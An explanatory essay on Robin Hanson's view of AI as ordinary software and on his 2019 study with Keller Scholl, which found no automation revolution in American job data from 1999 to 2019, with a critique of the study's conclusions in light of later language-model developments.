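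Hanson argued that evolution could not easily add code to the brain, because more code required more brain, which takes up space and energy. New abilities therefore had to come largely from organising existing code more efficiently. Over a very long time, he argued, this produced code that is less modular than human-written software but much better integrated, more general and slower to rot. He expected ems to keep the jobs that require a broad view and coordination with many other tasks, while artificial code handled narrow, fast-changing details.

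He also suggested a test using what he called "code-cubed", meaning code written by other artificial code. Poorly integrated code should produce even less integrated code, so code-cubed should rot faster than code written by people. A programmer said in the comments that this was true in one common case, the code that tools generate from the description of a database. Developers regenerate this code whenever the description changes and rarely edit it by hand. This is weak support, since such tools are very simple and make the code easy to regenerate.

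A reader on Overcoming Bias asked where neural networks belonged. The reply, evidently from Hanson, was that they were still a small though growing share of code, and that people had not yet learned much from experience about how they differed from other artificial code. Another commenter objected that Hanson had merged two kinds of adaptability, since a program can adapt well to new situations even if its code is too messy for engineers to change safely. Hanson accepted the distinction, which matters for neural networks because they can handle many new tasks but are hard to edit by hand.

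### What happened to the book

Hanson did not publish the book that Open Philanthropy hoped for. The publication list on his George Mason University page, which has entries up to July 2022, includes no book on AI as software, no collection of software cost models, and no growth model with a software sector from after 2016. It does include a chapter on employment among ems and a revised paperback of *The Age of Em*, both from the grant period, and a 2020 paper on job automation with Keller Scholl, which is discussed in the next section.

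Hanson published a second book, *The Elephant in the Brain*, with Kevin Simler in January 2018, but it was about the hidden motives behind everyday behaviour and was separate from the grant project. When a reader asked in June 2016 whether the grant would delay his "homo hypocritus" book, evidently this one, Hanson answered that it was already written and under review.

Hanson did not explain the missing book in any of these posts or in the 2019 interview. He may have found the cost models too poor, lost interest, or decided that studying the data on jobs was a better use of his time, but these are guesses. In the interview he called for a new book on the future, with twenty chapters on twenty scenarios, only one of them on AI risk, but he did not mention a book of his own on software.

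### How the two assumptions have fared

The first assumption, that AI would have costs and values like those of earlier software, has held up poorly for the field's main systems. Companies spend heavily to train one large model, which users then apply to programming, translation or mathematics by giving it ordinary written instructions. Hanson's scenario assumed that adaptation would be costly and advances narrow. The reader who proposed the logarithmic cost formula in 2016 also suggested that general ability might come from general training data, at many times the cost of raising a child to eighteen. That was closer to what happened, though he, like Hanson, expected each ability to need its own training.

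Large neural networks also do not fit neatly into Hanson's division between brain code and artificial code. Like brains as he described them, they are densely connected, hard to split into useful parts and unusually general. His theory may explain this similarity. A network has a fixed number of adjustable values during training, so it cannot simply add new code for each new task and has to reuse what it has, much as he thought evolution did.

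His expectations about machine-written code have held up somewhat better. In a January 2026 talk at MIT, *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, Jackson said that AI coding assistants often suggested code that did not work and broke existing functions. Some of Jackson's figures came from older models, and the best systems now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. There has been little time to find out whether their code also rots faster over several years.

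Progress has been somewhat uneven, but it has not come from a single discovery. Tillman (2026) attributes a recent acceleration in general AI capabilities largely to "test-time scaling", which lets a model use more computing power while it works on a problem, chiefly through long chains of reasoning. One technique that improves performance on many kinds of task is a larger advance than Hanson's scenario suggests. But it sped up progress without giving its inventors a lasting monopoly, and competing laboratories soon had their own reasoning models.

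The AI boom that Hanson expected to bust soon was larger than ever ten years later, but he can still point to the economy for support. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the speakers noted that AI had automated only a very small fraction of the economy. The speaker said Hanson likes to extrapolate from that share, which gives centuries until full automation. This method would miss a change in the trend, however, and a technology that can do many jobs may spread faster than earlier, narrower tools.

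The second assumption has held up better. No single company or government controls advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so the market is far from the many small suppliers Drexler envisioned. Hanson expected power to stay dispersed because each advance would be small and narrow. Instead, advances have been broad, and several rich competitors have kept up with one another. A lead of a few months could matter more if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

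Hanson later restated his general outlook in a passage that a critic quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* and found unpersuasive. Hanson wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards it may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. He again argued that growth has been steady because individual innovations are tiny compared with the world economy.

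By the autumn of 2026 Hanson was writing mostly about cultural drift, his term for harmful changes in a society's values that nothing corrects. His latest post on AI in that period, "Don't Other AIs", appeared on 25 September. He begins it by asking the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarise how people usually treat outsiders as alien.

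## The study of automation in American jobs, 1999 to 2019

Hanson's only statistical study of automation from these years is *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, a 14-page paper written with Keller Scholl, then at the Pardee RAND Graduate School in California. Scholl and Hanson (2019) found no sign in two decades of data that machines had begun to take over American jobs faster than before, or to take over different kinds of jobs.

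### The link to the grant

The paper's abstract and Hanson's blog posts about it do not mention Open Philanthropy, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that the grant helped pay for the work. Hanson lists the paper under "Futurism", next to *The Age of Em*, and he wrote in 2016 that the grant was his first support for futurist work. The subject also fits, since Hanson had expected the early stages of the AI-as-software scenario to show up in existing data. The dates are weaker evidence, because the paper appeared on 10 December 2019, six and a half months after the budgeted period ended, though work on it could well have started earlier.

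Scholl may have held the research assistant post in the budget, which George Mason University described only as a post for a non-student. An online profile, me.sh's *Keller Scholl*, lists him as a former research assistant at the "Center for Public Choice". George Mason has a Center for Study of Public Choice, whose *Center Programs* page lists Hanson among its faculty. But the profile has no dates and reads like machine-written text, and Scholl could have worked for somebody else there.

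### What a revolution should look like

In October 2019 a moderator told the Democratic candidates for US president that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs within ten years. Six of the twelve candidates on stage responded. Hanson opened *Automation*, his post announcing the study, with this exchange. He argued that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so if one were about to eliminate a quarter of all jobs, signs of it should already have appeared.

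He expected a new kind of automation technology to change how much automation there was, how fast it grew, or which kinds of jobs it affected. If learning software replaced factory machinery as the main source of automation, the kinds of jobs most exposed to automation should start to change, even while the total amount of automation was still small.

The test works only for revolutions that build up gradually. It would miss a technology that is nearly useless until it crosses some threshold, as Hanson expected of ems. The study can therefore be evidence that no revolution had begun by 2019, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one would begin in 2025.

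### The data

The data come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. SHRM's *Jobs at Risk Appendix*, a methods note from an American association for human resources staff, reproduces the question on automation, "How automated is your current job?" The two lowest answers are "not at all automated" and "slightly automated."

Scholl and Hanson had 1,505 of these ratings, which they call expert reports, for 832 types of job, or fewer than two per job on average over twenty years. The first report on each job has no earlier one to compare it with, so at most 673 reports (1,505 minus 832) could show a change. The 1,505 reports are plenty for comparing jobs with one another, but rather few for following any one job over time.

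Hanson's announcement gives the number of other job features as 153, while the abstract on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, gives 251. The authors probably added features between versions. The abstract is dated 27 December, and they uploaded a revised paper two days later. Hanson was already discussing the surprises in the results on 13 December, so his announcement probably describes the first version. The difference matters little, because in both versions 25 of the features provided most of the explanatory power.

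### Which jobs had more automation

The authors measured how well they could predict a job's automation rating with R², the share of the variation between ratings that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Someone who guesses the average rating for every job scores 0, and someone who predicts every rating exactly scores 1.

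They first tried to predict automation from a job's pay and employment. In simple economic theory, a machine that can do a job is worth more to employers if the job is well paid and many people do it. They then added two sets of scores that other researchers had created to predict which jobs were vulnerable to future automation. All of these predicted automation in the expected direction, but together they reached an R² of only about 0.15. At that R², the typical error is just 8% smaller than from guessing the average, since the square root of 1 − 0.15 is about 0.92.

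The best 25 O*NET features reached an R² of about 0.55, which cuts the typical error by a third. With those features in the model, pay, employment and the vulnerability scores added little. Choosing the best 25 of 251 features makes a model look better than it is, because some will match the ratings by luck. But by a rough calculation, the best 25 of 251 columns of random numbers would reach an R² of only about 0.1 in a data set of this size, so luck cannot explain most of the result.

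The strongest predictor of automation was "Pace Determined By Speed Of Equipment". Others were the importance of repeating the same tasks, working indoors in a controlled environment, and frequent letters and memos, which Hanson took as a sign of short, standardised messages. Jobs involving creative thinking, mathematics or physical closeness to other people tended to be less automated. This pattern is typical of traditional machinery, but some of the predictors come close to describing automation itself. Workers whose pace depends on a machine will naturally call their jobs automated, and both answers come from the same questionnaire. The 25 features therefore describe automated jobs well but are less useful for explaining why employers automated them.

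The study only needed a model that described the data well. The best model did not change between 1999 and 2019. This is the study's most convincing result, because it directly contradicts the idea that some new technology had already begun to reach different kinds of work. The vulnerability scores also count against that idea. Their creators meant to identify the jobs that new technology would threaten next, but the scores largely identified jobs that older machines had already changed.

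### Jobs that became easier to automate

The average automation rating did not change significantly over the twenty years, but the features of jobs shifted towards those that predict automation. The shift was large enough to raise the predicted rating by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would move a job from the middle of the 1999 ranking to above 63% of jobs.

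In *Automation As Colonization Wave* (2019), Hanson compared the spread of automation to the settlement of a continent. Farmland is worth clearing when there are neighbours to trade with, so new settlements appear next to old ones. Settlement can continue this way for a long time without any advance in farming. Hanson thought that once a machine does one task, the tasks around it similarly tend to get more regular inputs and more formal records, which makes them easier to automate. Much of the automation of recent decades might therefore come from old technology slowly reaching its potential.

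The study did not test this idea directly, which would require data on which tasks are next to each other and the order in which employers automated them. Hanson also accepted in a comment that an uneven landscape would make the process lumpier, as when settlers cross a mountain range and find a good valley on the other side. Gradual spread in the past therefore does not rule out a sudden burst later.

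One reader of a later post suggested a different reason for the delay. He had spent years working on software to automate the jobs of air traffic controllers, inspection mechanics and genome analysts, among others, and said that people who felt threatened had stopped every project.

It is unclear why the ratings did not rise if jobs became so much more suitable for automation. The paper concedes that the standards behind the ratings may have drifted, in which case automation may have increased greatly. Somebody who called an office job highly automated in 1999 because it involved a spreadsheet might have regarded the spreadsheet as ordinary equipment by 2019.

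If drift raised everyone's standards by the same amount, the average would hide real growth in automation, but the order of jobs within any one year would stay the same. The evidence for a stable pattern of automation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a stable quantity. The abstract reports no sign of a revolution in either, without separating the two.

### Pay and employment

Scholl and Hanson then tested whether jobs that became more automated lost workers or pay, and found that on average they lost neither. Only one of their six estimates was statistically significant, and it linked more automation to more employment. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck, so this is poor evidence that automation creates jobs.

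They also found that pay and employment tended to rise and fall together. This suggests that demand for workers was changing, because employers who want more workers hire more and pay more, whereas when more people want a job, employment rises and pay falls. These changes in demand seemed weaker in jobs where automation increased. Workers' education levels also tended to rise when demand fell, perhaps because employers are more particular about qualifications when they aren't short of workers.

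*Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020), an independent study covering 2005 to 2015, similarly found that an occupation's initial degree of automation was only weakly related to how its employment changed afterwards. Most of the change in what Americans did at work happened within occupations rather than through people moving between them. The weak link to employment casts some doubt on SHRM's use of the same O*NET question to estimate how many workers machines might displace.

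A finding of no effect can also come from poor measurement. If two people answer differently about a job that has not changed, the data show a false change in automation, which cannot predict anything. If half the variation in measured changes were random error of this sort, the estimated effect on pay would be about half the true effect, and easy to miss with so few repeat reports.

### Do workers have "little to fear"?

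The abstract on SSRN ends with the much bolder claim that, since more automation had not led to changes in pay or employment, workers "have little to fear if such a revolution does come".

The paper's reassurance to workers about a future automation revolution does not follow from its evidence. Scholl and Hanson defined a revolution as a change in how automation behaves, and they argued that none occurred between 1999 and 2019. Those years are therefore good evidence only about more of the same kind of automation. To reassure workers about a revolution, Scholl and Hanson had to assume that it would affect pay and jobs as earlier automation had.

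The study's findings are also hard to apply to much wider automation. The study compares jobs with one another, so it can show whether jobs that became more automated did worse than jobs that did not. If machines reduced demand for nearly all human work at once, every job could do worse and the comparison would not show the decline. Workers displaced by limited automation can also move to jobs that machines have not reached, which is harder when automation reaches most jobs.

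Hanson was more careful in *Automation*, where he wrote only that the results offered little support for predictions of large net losses, which is a fair reading of the data. The paper appeared in *Economics Letters* in August 2020, after peer review and heavy cutting, and its new 40-word abstract contains no reassurance to workers. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson complained that the working paper had received no media attention while alarming forecasts still got plenty. Economists paid little attention either, at least at first. His publication list shows three citations by April 2022.

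### Evidence since 2019

The data ended three years before the large language model ChatGPT was released to the public in late 2022. In May 2025 Hanson added a sentence to *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data did not change the results much, but he gave no figures. If O*NET kept adding reports at the earlier average of about 75 a year, only about 150 would date from after ChatGPT's release, and many of those would describe workplaces that had barely begun to use it. The update is decent evidence that the 2010s boom in deep learning did not transform American jobs a few years later, but it is weak evidence about the effects of language models.

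In the original results, jobs that involved more creative thinking or mathematics tended to have lower automation ratings up to 2019. Language models now do a good deal of both. If these models are transforming work, those two job features should stop predicting low ratings, perhaps well before total employment changes.

More recent research also gives reasons to distrust averages across jobs. The MIT economist David Autor tracked the tasks that employers added to and removed from job descriptions between 1977 and 2018. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* describes how software took over the simpler parts of proofreading and the remaining work became more specialised. Proofreaders' pay rose while their numbers fell. Where automation removes the expert tasks instead, less qualified people can enter the occupation, so employment grows and pay falls. A study that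 averages the two kinds of occupation could find no effect on pay or employment, even though automation had strongly affected both.

Workers within one occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025) argue that when AI takes over some of a job's tasks, people who are good at the remaining tasks can gain, so working in an exposed occupation need not mean lower pay. They add that AI may be disruptive in this way even if nobody loses a job. Scholl and Hanson used average pay by occupation, which would not reveal these individual gains and losses.

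Early evidence on how language models affected total employment was closer to what Hanson would have expected. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, an undated newsletter on the economics of AI, reported that the overall effect so far was small, though AI may have reduced entry-level hiring, and that economists needed better data on who was using AI. Fewer junior jobs could matter more later. The newsletter also described a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, in which on-the-job training stops working if a person with AI adds too little to what AI can do alone. Employers would then lose a source of experienced staff, and current employment data would show little sign of this beforehand.
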